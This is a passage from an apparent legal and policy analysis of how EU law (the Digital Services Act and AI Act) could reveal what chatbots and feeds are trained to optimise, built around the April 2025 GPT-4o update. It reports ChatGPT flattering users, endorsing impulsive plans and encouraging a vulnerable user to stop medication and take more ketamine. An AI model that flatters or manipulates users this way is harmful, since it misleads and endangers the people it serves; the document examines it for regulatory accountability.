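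The team had failed on five of seven points. They worked full time at universities but had not shown that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted more detail on data security, their independence from commercial interests, why they had chosen those data and periods, and what they would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like one for a research grant, and now advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. The result is still discouraging, because two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

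If the regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a reasoned request, an order that sets out the data, the date of access and the conditions. The company could then have objected on the ground that it did not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. The Act and the European Commission's delegated regulation set these limits:

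| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the application | Coordinator of establishment | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator of establishment | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
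| Finish the mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

The steps take nearly eight months if both sides use all their time, and either side can also go to court. The coordinator can refuse mediation, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the delegated regulation, commercial considerations are a reason to change how a researcher gets access, for instance by having them work on the company's data inside a secure computing environment. They do not automatically justify a refusal. A platform that called its ranking weights a trade secret would therefore have a good argument for strict conditions on access, but a weaker one for withholding the weights altogether.

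### Whether researchers can ask for the ranking formula

In another recital, the European Commission gives examples of the data that researchers can request. These include data on content recommendations, such as the data a company uses to personalize them, and data from tests of new features before launch, "including the results of A/B tests". The examples do not include ranking design, weights or objectives. Of the three GPT-4o facts, only the results of the user experiments clearly match an example. That example covers tests before launch, whereas a holdout group runs for months after launch.

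The list is open-ended, so a researcher could still ask for weights. The delegated regulation also requires companies to supply any documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as records of changes and descriptions of the system's architecture. Someone studying which posts users saw could plausibly argue that they need to know when the formula changed to understand the data.

Companies will probably resist that argument, because neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined ten company submissions to the Commission's consultation on the draft. Booking.com and Amazon wanted the word to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data for researchers. The narrow definition would include a log of every video that users watched but exclude a memo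 with instructions for engineers to increase viewing time, although researchers would learn more about the objective from the memo.

Researchers must also specify data they have never seen and justify requesting it, a problem that Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls the "data standoff". Companies are supposed to reduce this problem by publishing catalogues of the data they hold. Annabell found that Zalando, the online clothes shop, offered the widest range, including A/B tests, while Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and tools. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* groups its examples by type of risk, such as illegal content or public health. Researchers may request data that isn't in a catalogue, but they have to guess that it exists and show why their study needs it.

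### What researchers have received

Before the rules took effect, 103 researchers surveyed for the Irish regulator planned to make a total of 602 applications in the first twelve months, according to Mason Hayes & Curran. But coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes them as mainly about social media and lists illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features as typical subjects.

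Regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September, according to a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, which Bruns (2026) describes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller also called the companies' catalogues highly superficial and noted that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each one. Separate applications would slow comparisons of what different feeds maximize, even after regulators start approving them.

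AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, sent one of the early applications to the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the request, which concerned AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. The group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It fears that newspapers and other sources of reliable information will lose the visitors they depend on.

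Google assessed the risks of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, and the Commission was reviewing that assessment in August 2025, according to *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* (Ferrari, 2025). AlgorithmWatch complained that the details remained "mysterious". Oliver Marsh, the group's head of tech research, said companies had continually asked researchers to trust their data on risks, and now "we may actually see that data ourselves". As of Weller's lecture ten and a half months later, researchers had not seen that data under this procedure. AlgorithmWatch had first requested data in February 2024, on chatbots and the European elections, and then waited 20 months for the rules to come into force.

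Even if the request succeeded, the group would learn how AI Overviews affect visits to websites, but not what Google designed the Overviews to maximize. Studying that effect is sensible for a group worried about the press, and it suits a law about risks. The new procedure could therefore work well for years without anyone using it to find out what a system is optimized for.

### Confidential access or publication

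These powers do not appear to have made any platform's ranking objective public. According to the Commission's findings, TikTok relies on viewing time, but TikTok already listed watching and skipping videos as influences on its feed, and the findings do not show how much viewing time counts. The weights known for X come from code the company released itself. A final decision on TikTok may contain more, since the Commission must publish its decisions, though without the company's confidential information.

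Journalists have sometimes done better. Martin recounts that Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review, which showed that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not get design changes made to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A regulator could ask about this kind of experiment under Article 40(3).

Confidential access has advantages. A company can give a regulator or a vetted researcher far more than it could safely publish, such as the viewing histories of individual users. Goanta and Iamnitchi defend strict vetting even after being rejected themselves, because such data could expose serious weaknesses in European society. Secrecy also makes it harder to game the system, and the Commission keeps its own test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. The TikTok case suggests that a regulator with internal documents can push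 for a different objective, which a notice to users could not do by itself.

Because only a few people have access, everyone else has to trust them. Other academics may be unable to check a study if the research team cannot share its data, as Goanta and Iamnitchi acknowledge. AlgorithmWatch doubts that findings from such research will lead to enforcement. In its TikTok investigation, the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on the feed, and people kept using the feed during that time without knowing what the Commission had learned.

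Much of the case for secrecy concerns users' records, but a list of predicted actions and their weights contains no personal data. The trade-secret argument is stronger, although X has published its weights and continues to operate, which at least shows that a large platform can do so. It would make sense to publish the objective and each important change to it, and to limit access to individual users' records to regulators and researchers.

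Publication would also help if TikTok agrees to stop relying on viewing time, as the Commission wants. Users might notice that their feeds had changed, but they could not tell whether the company had removed viewing time from the formula or only reduced its weight. The same problem would arise under the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. As Martin describes it, the Act would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A platform could add one survey question to its formula, give the answer a tiny weight, and argue that it had complied. No one could tell how little had changed without seeing the weights.

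## ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first chatbot to enter the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, and only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had been designated as very large search engines before it. From January 2027 regulators, auditors and vetted researchers will have the same powers over OpenAI that they already have over TikTok and X. Their ability to use those powers to examine ChatGPT's reward signals depends largely on whether the Commission designated the whole chatbot or only its search function, and the announcement can be read either way.

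### What the Commission decided and when it takes effect

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that OpenAI had declared at least 45 million average monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, the threshold for designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts ChatGPT ahead of Bing, which has 119 million users, and at less than half of Google Search's 364 million. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company's published EU figures count only people who use ChatGPT to search.

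The Commission also had to find that ChatGPT is a search engine. PPC Land reports that it did so in a single paragraph, reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it is an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. Two days later, Mast (2026) pointed out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had published only this brief explanation, not the decision itself.

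Reports differ on when OpenAI must comply with the stricter duties. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) and Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) give the end of November, while PPC Land gives the end of December. The Commission's page allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", so November must be a mistake. The December and January dates are consistent, because if OpenAI was notified on 31 August, the four months expire at the end of December and the duties apply from the start of January. Mast adds that nothing happens automatically if OpenAI misses the deadline, so the Commission would have to act.

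### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information. ChatGPT gained web search in October 2024. The feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2025, and the Commission began to assess whether it could designate the service. Agence Europe reported that the Commission aimed to finish the assessment in the first quarter of 2026, but the Commission took five months longer.

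Supporters of designation relied on the phrase "in any format" in the legal definition of a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that a service which reads websites and summarizes them functions as a search engine, even if it returns a paragraph instead of a list of links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) adds that a recital of the AI Act expressly includes, as an example of AI used to provide a search engine, a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into one answer. Some publishers block ChatGPT from their sites, but the definition allows for that because it covers services that search, "in principle", all websites. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Google itself indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

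In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, the legal scholar Joan Barata objected that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search, and wanted to distinguish tools that assist a search from those that deliver elaborate answers, "even if originally based on search". MLex reported that a group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two and, if two, whether this would leave gaps in the rules.

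Lorente and Gardhouse would close any such gap by treating ChatGPT as a search engine even when it doesn't search. They reason that the model absorbed much of the internet in training and retrieves that knowledge somewhat like looking things up in an index. This analogy seems weak, because a model that answers from memory does not search any website when the user asks, and usually cannot identify where a statement came from. Moreover, the recital they cite describes a chatbot that does search. Their argument for the search-enabled version is much better. Mast, who finds the Commission's classification defensible, limits the label to chatbots that search the web and use the results.

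### No clear duty to state the main parameters

On the Act's plain wording, OpenAI does not have to describe ChatGPT's main parameters. Article 27 imposes that duty on "providers of online platforms". An online platform stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, and the Act treats search engines separately. Article 3(s) also defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform". This reading fits Freshfields' view that the duty does not extend to search engines. PPC Land writes that a designated search engine must disclose its ranking parameters, but does not say which provision requires this.

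The Act is not quite consistent, however. Article 38, on options without profiling, covers very large search engines that use recommender systems, which would make little sense if only platforms could have such systems. Article 3(s) also covers search results. A court might conclude that the legislators thought of search rankings as recommendations throughout the Act. But they named search engines in Articles 34, 38 and 40 and not in Article 27, which suggests that the omission was deliberate.

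PPC Land's statement would be true of the older Platform-to-Business Regulation, which does cover search engines. But that law concerns how websites rank in search results, so it is poorly suited to examining a chatbot's training.

Part of ChatGPT may also be an online platform. Paying users can create custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and documents, and publish them for other users to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that custom GPTs, unlike ordinary private conversations, meet the definition of a platform because any registered user can find and open them. If so, OpenAI might have to describe how it recommends custom GPTs to users. That description would explain why one custom GPT is listed above another, but not what OpenAI rewarded when it trained the underlying model.

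### Whether an answer is a recommendation

Even if Article 27 applied to search engines, it would cover only systems that "suggest" specific information or "prioritise" it. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a cheap vacuum cleaner. If ChatGPT searches the web, names three models in order and links to four reviews, it is selecting and ranking information much as a search engine does. But if the user then says they plan to quit a steady job to sell vacuum cleaners, and ChatGPT replies without searching that this is a brilliant idea, it is writing new text rather than ranking existing items.

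The reply about the market stall is the kind that went wrong in April 2025. If it counts as prioritizing information because the model emphasized encouragement and left out the risks, then any program that writes text is a recommender system, because all writing involves choosing what to include. Legislators wrote the Act with services that distribute other people's material in mind. Mast makes the same point about the Act as a whole, and expects some of its provisions to fit chatbots badly because chatbots also produce their own content.

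Oster and Busch (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media regulators. They classify AI-generated answers as generally the provider's own content, and the linked sources as other people's content, to which the transparency rules for intermediaries apply in principle. They also recommend that the German states create a separate legal category for AI search engines, with a duty to be transparent about how they select and rank material. This proposal would be less necessary if existing law already imposed an adequate transparency duty on them.

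Under this division, the disclosure requirement could still cover a few reward signals. If OpenAI rewards the model in post-training for citing well-known news sites, that reward influences which links users see, and a description of the main parameters ought to mention it. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings has a less direct effect on links. It might lead the model to pick sources that agree with the user, but OpenAI could describe its source selection accurately without mentioning user ratings.

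### What the risk assessment covers

Article 34 is more promising because it explicitly covers search engines and does not depend on the definition of a recommender system. OpenAI must assess the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". In doing so, it must consider how the design of its recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system" influences those risks. The risks include serious negative consequences for users' physical and mental well-being.

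A reward signal that makes a chatbot flatter people fits this description well. Lorente and Gardhouse recount a New York Times investigation of an emotionally vulnerable user whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced. It encouraged the user to stop taking prescribed medication and to take more ketamine. They also cite a recital that traces systemic risks partly to how large services optimize their design for their business models. This concern became more relevant to ChatGPT when it began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, because advertising gives a company a reason to keep people chatting longer.

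OpenAI could reply that the designation doesn't cover such conversations. The user count that triggered it includes only search users, and the Commission has designated parts of services before. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Snapchat's designation covered its social network but not its messaging. In January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp based on the users of its Channels feature. If ChatGPT's search is like WhatsApp's Channels, its ordinary conversations would be like private messages, and OpenAI would have to assess only the risks of search.

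Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued for designation as early as 2023, doubt that the boundary between search and chat is so firm. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Even if the Commission designated only search, they think the chat function is arguably a "related system" under Article 34(1), and OpenAI would then have to assess its risks anyway. They think Article 34 could be used to examine the design of the underlying model more broadly, from its training data to the ranking of its output. PPC Land similarly reports that the Commission's investigative powers extend to the functions behind a designated service and, where applicable, to "any related system".

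Their conclusion seems right. Snapchat can run its messaging without its public feed, but if the same trained model writes ChatGPT's answers with and without a web search, the reward signals can't be separated in the same way. A model trained to please users may also do so when it searches, for instance by citing the one study that supports a user's theory and omitting five that contradict it. The reward signals would then be part of the search engine's design, even on the narrowest reading of what the Commission designated. This argument would be weaker if OpenAI used a separately trained model for searches, and it doesn't show that the company must assess conversations that involve no search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of prompts that use search, so the narrowest reading could exclude more than half of ChatGPT prompts.

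Mast suggests a division of labour in which the AI Act covers risks in the model and the Digital Services Act covers how people use the service built on it. OpenAI might argue from this that post-training falls under the AI Act rather than the Digital Services Act. But Mast presents the two laws as complementary, and a company cannot assess a service's effects on mental well-being well if it ignores what it trained the service to do.

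Mast notes that chatbot developers test their systems in laboratory conditions and wants the risk assessment to include how people in the EU use them in practice. An assessment that only collected OpenAI's own test results from April 2025 could have rated the faulty version of GPT-4o as safe.

Services must also assess risks before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This duty could have produced a report before the April update, but OpenAI would probably have seen no need for one, because it considered the new signal an improvement and a change to training is not obviously a new function. The Commission could settle the point by stating that a significant change to a designated chatbot's reward signals triggers this duty.

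The public may learn little about the reward from even a thorough assessment. Article 34 requires OpenAI to analyse risks, but the company could write that it had examined and reduced sycophancy without naming any reward signal or its weight. OpenAI must give the Commission the supporting documents on request, but it need not publish its report until three months after receiving the yearly audit, and it can remove confidential information first. Since its duties begin in January 2027, the first public version may not appear until early 2028.

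The Commission can punish a poor assessment. In May 2026, about two years after designating the online marketplace Temu, it fined the company €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. A case about ChatGPT would probably be harder, because an inspector can buy a dangerous toy and test it, while the harm from a flattering chatbot builds up over many private conversations.

### A researcher's request for the three GPT-4o facts

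Suppose that in February 2027 a psychologist and a computer scientist at an Irish university apply to Coimisiún na Meán, the coordinator responsible for ChatGPT, for data on the April 2025 update. They want to know whether rewarding thumbs-up ratings made ChatGPT more likely to endorse delusions and impulsive plans. They base their application on the risk to users' mental well-being.

The researchers would do well to build their request around data. If they asked only what OpenAI rewarded, they could be told that researchers can request data but not explanations. They therefore request the results of the A/B test run before the launch and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from EU users in the surrounding months, with identities removed. They also ask for the record of changes to the reward signals, and the weight of each signal, as documentation needed to understand those data.

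| Fact | Argument for access | Likely objection | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings entered the reward | Researchers need the date and nature of the change to interpret the ratings | The change concerned chat and not search | Access, since OpenAI has already made the main fact public |
| How much the ratings counted | Without the weight, nobody can tell whether a small or a large dose caused the effect | Trade secret, and not "data" | Refusal, or access to a range or an exact figure under strict conditions |
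| What the user experiments showed | The Commission's rules give A/B tests before launch as an example | The test is old, and the version was withdrawn within days | Access in a secure environment, if OpenAI still has the results |

Before OpenAI could object, the regulator would have to decide whether the study concerned a systemic risk of the designated service. A cautious official might reject it because it was about conversations, and that decision would be hard to contest because the reasoning of August 2026 is unpublished. The researchers could improve their chances by including answers that used web search, so that at least part of the study would qualify under a narrow reading.

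The age of the data is another difficulty. The Commission had not yet designated ChatGPT in April 2025, and OpenAI soon withdrew the faulty version. Article 40(4) does not limit requests to data from after a designation, and the applicants could argue that the episode helps explain a continuing risk, because OpenAI has described user ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. But OpenAI had no duty under these rules to keep the records for researchers and may no longer have them.

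OpenAI's claim to trade secrets would be strongest for the weights, since a competitor could learn something from them about how to train a popular chatbot. The regulator could let the researchers see the weights only on OpenAI's own systems. Vetted researchers must publish their results, so the public might eventually read that a higher weight on user ratings was associated with more flattery, while the weights stayed secret.

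If both sides used all the time the procedure allows, the researchers would get their data around the end of September 2027, almost two and a half years after the update. Even if they had applied on the day OpenAI finished the rollout, the 80 working days for the first decision would have run until the second half of August 2025, well over three months after OpenAI withdrew the faulty version.

Even this outcome seems optimistic given the record so far. PPC Land reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's coordinator received by the end of 2025, and no regulator had approved one by mid-September 2026.

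Researchers who do not want to wait can use Article 40(12), which gives them access to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, without the full vetting procedure. This is useful for studying social networks, where posts are public, but most activity on ChatGPT is private, so researchers would have to rely largely on asking the chatbot test questions themselves. Such tests might well have detected the flattery in April 2025, but they could not have shown that user ratings contributed to it.

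### Where other chatbots stand

Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they pass the user threshold. According to Agence Europe, the Commission indicated in October 2025 that large AI models could also come under the Act if a company integrated them into an already designated service. Examples include Grok on X, which the Commission is already investigating, and the AI Overviews in Google Search. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that Meta has begun to let users share their chatbot conversations publicly, which arguably makes the chatbot an online platform and might also bring it under the Act.

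Companies may sometimes accept the label. Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2026 the Commission decided under another law, the Digital Markets Act, that chatbots with search functions can get access to Google's search data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine. A developer that claimed to run a search engine to get the data would find it awkward to deny this when the Commission counted its users.

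Chatbots that people use mainly for company are the hardest to bring under the Digital Services Act's rules for very large services. If a companion chatbot never searches the web and keeps its conversations private, it is neither a search engine on the usual reading of Article 3(j) nor an online platform. Its maker would not have to carry out a risk assessment under Article 34, however many Europeans used the chatbot and whatever it was trained to maximize.

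## The AI Act's duty to document what a model is designed to optimise for

A companion chatbot that never searches the web may fall outside the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, but the language model behind it can still come under the AI Act, however few people use the chatbot. The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its provider, and must record "what the model is designed to optimise for". The Digital Services Act contains nothing so direct about objectives.

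### What providers must record

Article 53(1)(a) requires a provider to draw up technical documentation of its model and keep it up to date. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must cover the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and include at least the items in Annex XI. Point 2(b) of the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* covers what the model is designed to optimise for, the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable".

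The last phrase is puzzling because a language model's parameters are ordinarily the numbers that training adjusts, and no provider could explain the relevance of several hundred billion of them. Annex XI itself uses the word in this sense when it requires the "number of parameters". The phrase makes more sense if parameters are the factors that count toward the objective, roughly as in the Digital Services Act's "main parameters". For a chatbot, these would be the reward signals, and their relevance would be how much each one influenced training.

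"Relevance" may be a better word than "weight". Suppose a provider gives its main reward model 80% of the total score and user ratings 20%. If two typical answers to the same prompt differ by 0.1 on the main signal and by 0.5 on user ratings, the main signal changes the total by 0.08 and the ratings change it by 0.10. The ratings determine which answer the training favors, although their weight is a quarter of the main signal's. A proper explanation of the signals' relevance would have to include this.

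The wording comes from Annex IV, the Act's documentation list for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The *Model Documentation Template*, a guide for developers, summarizes the corresponding item as what the system is designed to optimize for, along with potential trade-offs. The phrase suits an applicant-ranking system quite well, since the developer might have designed it to predict who will stay in the job for two years, with parameters such as work experience and exam results. It suits a chatbot less well, because the developer trains it in several stages with different objectives.

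The copied phrase now applies earlier than the original because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change Article 53. Reed Smith (2026) describes the Omnibus as in force since 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

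Providers must supply the items in the first part of Annex XI "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This wording can excuse a small developer from giving a long explanation. By the same logic, the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should give more detail than most.

The second part of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), a threshold that the models behind the leading chatbots almost certainly exceed. The European Commission can also designate other models.

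The provider of such a model must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, with the results. Where applicable, it must also describe the measures it has taken for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and alignment is the effort to make it behave as its developers intend. Post-training a chatbot on a reward signal is a common example of both.

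### The 400-word answer

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show that they comply. Its Transparency Chapter, which Oliver and Bommasani introduce in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turns the first part of Annex XI into a form. Signatories may fill in the form or document the same information in another way.

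The *Model Documentation Form* combines the objective with the rest of the training process in one entry, with a recommended length of 400 words. A second entry, with a recommended length of 200 words, covers how and why the provider made its key design choices in training. In the form's sample answer for the first entry, the provider trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of text "using the cross-entropy loss", a standard measure of how poor the predictions are. It then post-trains the model "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", or ten passes through the data, to align it with human values and make it more useful.

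The sample specifies the measure that the first stage, next-word prediction, is meant to improve. For the second stage, post-training, it gives only a kind of data, human preferences, and a general aim. Those preferences might be the choices of paid raters who compared answers for accuracy, or thumbs-up ratings from users who liked being complimented. A provider could train two very different chatbots on these two datasets and describe both in the same words.

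The sample answer would have revealed none of the three GPT-4o facts, and OpenAI could have used it for the model both before and after the April 2025 update. It does not show whether user ratings entered the reward, because its description fits either kind of preference. It also gives no relative weights and does not mention experiments on users.

Other entries in the form help a little. Providers tick a box if their training, testing or validation data include "User data", and they describe, in a recommended 300 words, how they obtained, selected and annotated the data. An honest provider would probably mention thumbs-up ratings in that description. But OpenAI ordinarily trains on such ratings, so it might have given the same answers before the update.

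A useful answer fits within the recommended length. A hypothetical entry might read: "Post-training optimised the model for a combined score. Half came from a reward model trained on paid raters' choices, 30% from automatic checks of code and calculations, and 20% from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which we added in April 2025." This discloses the first two facts in about 40 words. For the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, the form requires providers to report the computation and energy they used in training to at least two significant figures, but it has no comparable requirement for reward signals.

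A general answer also weakens the duty to keep the record current. Under the Code, signatories update their documentation when its contents change, including for new versions of the same model, and keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. This could be very useful because an inspector could compare entries from before and after a change in training. But if the entry only mentions a dataset of human preferences, a company can add a new reward signal without having to update it.

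### Whether a general answer satisfies the law

Annex XI arguably already covers reward signals, because it requires providers to document what a model is designed to optimize for. Developers train a chatbot to raise its reward, so the reward is literally what they designed it to optimize for in post-training. Annex XI also requires the rationale for key design choices, and adding user ratings to the reward is such a choice. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its alignment and fine-tuning measures in detail.

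The form's sample answer supports this argument in one respect, because it includes the measure used in training, the loss for next-word prediction. Nothing in Annex XI suggests that providers can omit the measure used in post-training. The sample could be a complete answer for a simple model trained on a single preference dataset, but for a model trained on several reward signals it would leave out most of what the developers did.

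A provider's lawyer would point out that "designed to" can refer to a purpose as easily as to a formula. A company might write that it designed its model to be helpful, honest and safe, and argue that reward signals are only the technical means to that end. It could also rely on the qualifier "as applicable". Point 2 of Annex XI requires a "detailed description" of the model's elements but only "relevant information" about the development process. The form uses the even milder phrase "general description".

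Article 53(4) strengthens this defence by allowing providers to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. A company that follows the Code's own sample can reasonably expect regulators to accept the result, and the AI Office would find it awkward to fine anyone for copying an example from a document it helped create. But the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company can therefore follow the Code and still breach the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide what Annex XI means.

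The law is best read as requiring providers to identify each important reward signal and explain roughly how much it mattered. It is less clear that they must give exact weights, since a provider could explain relevance by writing that user ratings had a minor influence. In practice, general answers are probably safe until the AI Office rejects one. The Office has little reason to do so on its own initiative, because nobody outside the company and the authorities can see the answer and complain.

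The results of user experiments are harder to obtain under either reading. The form has no entry for test results. Article 53(1)(a) mentions the results of the model's evaluation, but Annex XI details them only for models with systemic risk. An A/B test arguably counts as one of the "other evaluation methodologies" that Annex XI allows. A company could object that the test measured whether people liked a product, not the model's risks. That objection would be weak for GPT-4o, because OpenAI relied on the favourable A/B result when it decided to launch the update.

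### Who can read the documentation

The AI Office receives the documentation only on request. National authorities can obtain parts of it through the AI Office when they need them for their own supervision, mainly to check high-risk systems that one company has built on another company's model. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose, and under the Code it can cover only the entries that are strictly necessary.

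Business customers that build products on the model receive a shorter list without having to ask. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. It has no item on what the model is designed to optimize for, so these customers do not receive the form's entries on the training process and the design rationale.

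| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Business customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, training process and reasons for design choices | On request | No | No |
| How the company obtained, selected and annotated data | On request | No | No, apart from the training-data summary |
| Whether the data include user data | On request | Yes | In the training-data summary |
| Evaluation results and alignment measures, for models with systemic risk | On request | No | No |

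A firm that builds a tutoring service on another company's model may therefore learn that the model was trained on user data, but it will not learn whether the model was trained to imitate users' messages or to win their approval. The difference matters a good deal for a tutor, which has to tell pupils when they are wrong.

Under the Code, the firm can also ask a signatory for any additional information it needs for a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", which the signatory normally provides within 14 days. A tendency to flatter is surely a limitation in a tutor, so the firm could ask whether user ratings influenced the training. But the provider is allowed to withhold trade secrets, and it could answer with a test score for flattery without disclosing the reward signals.

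The public receives none of the documentation under Article 53(1)(a) or (b). The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, but that is a separate duty about data.

Article 78 requires officials who obtain the documentation to keep it secure and to protect confidential business information and trade secrets. A company can therefore tell the AI Office the weight of each reward signal without telling its competitors, which removes one objection to answering frankly. But the office could also learn that a popular chatbot's training had changed for the worse and be unable to publish the details.

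### Which models and companies the duty covers

The duty applies to models that providers place on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o is an older model, so OpenAI had no duty to document its objective under the AI Act when the April 2025 update went wrong. Even if the same update had come in April 2026, OpenAI would probably have had until August 2027 to document the objective.

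CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported in 2025 that Google and OpenAI had agreed to sign the Code, while Meta refused, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. According to the European Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed. Meta must still comply with Article 53 but has to demonstrate compliance another way, and it cannot cite the Code's sample answer in its defence if the AI Office finds its documentation too vague.

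Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, unless the model has systemic risk. This exemption is less reasonable for objectives than for most other documentation items, because anyone can download an open model and count its parameters, but the parameters do not show what its developers rewarded.

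A larger gap concerns companies that retrain someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company counts as a provider only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose a small firm post-trains an existing model to keep lonely users talking for as long as possible. This normally takes far less computation than the threshold, so the firm would not have to document its new objective under Article 53, and the original provider's record would describe only the earlier training.

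If the firm did exceed the threshold, it would have to document only its modification, including any new training data. That duty would cover its reward signal, so a threshold based on changes to the objective instead of computation would apply to this case without requiring the firm to document the original model.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can ask a provider for more detail if an entry is vague. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation "or any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must specify the information and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A sentence about human preferences might pass as a general description in a form, but a provider that gave the same answer to a direct request for a list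 of reward signals would risk a fine for incompleteness.

Such a request must relate to a duty under the Act. For large chatbots, this could be the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission says include "harmful manipulation". Officials could reasonably ask whether a company rewarded its model for pleasing users, and request every version of the training-process entry, the dates on which reward signals changed, the weights of those signals, and the A/B test results. If OpenAI had to answer fully, the office would learn all three GPT-4o facts. As with the powers under the Digital Services Act, this would happen only if an official thought to ask.

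If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists programming interfaces and source code among the possible forms of access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that access can include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the inspectors are doing.

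Employee-level access matters because the finished chatbot ordinarily runs without its reward model. An inspector with a post-training engineer's access could look up the reward signals and run test answers through the reward model. The regulation's reference to employees' access weakens an objection a company might raise, that its reward model is separate software and not part of the general-purpose model under evaluation, although no reported case has tested this objection.

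The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can impose interim measures before opening formal proceedings.

### How the AI Office has used its powers since August 2026

The AI Office could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It still regards informal compliance dialogues with companies as its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

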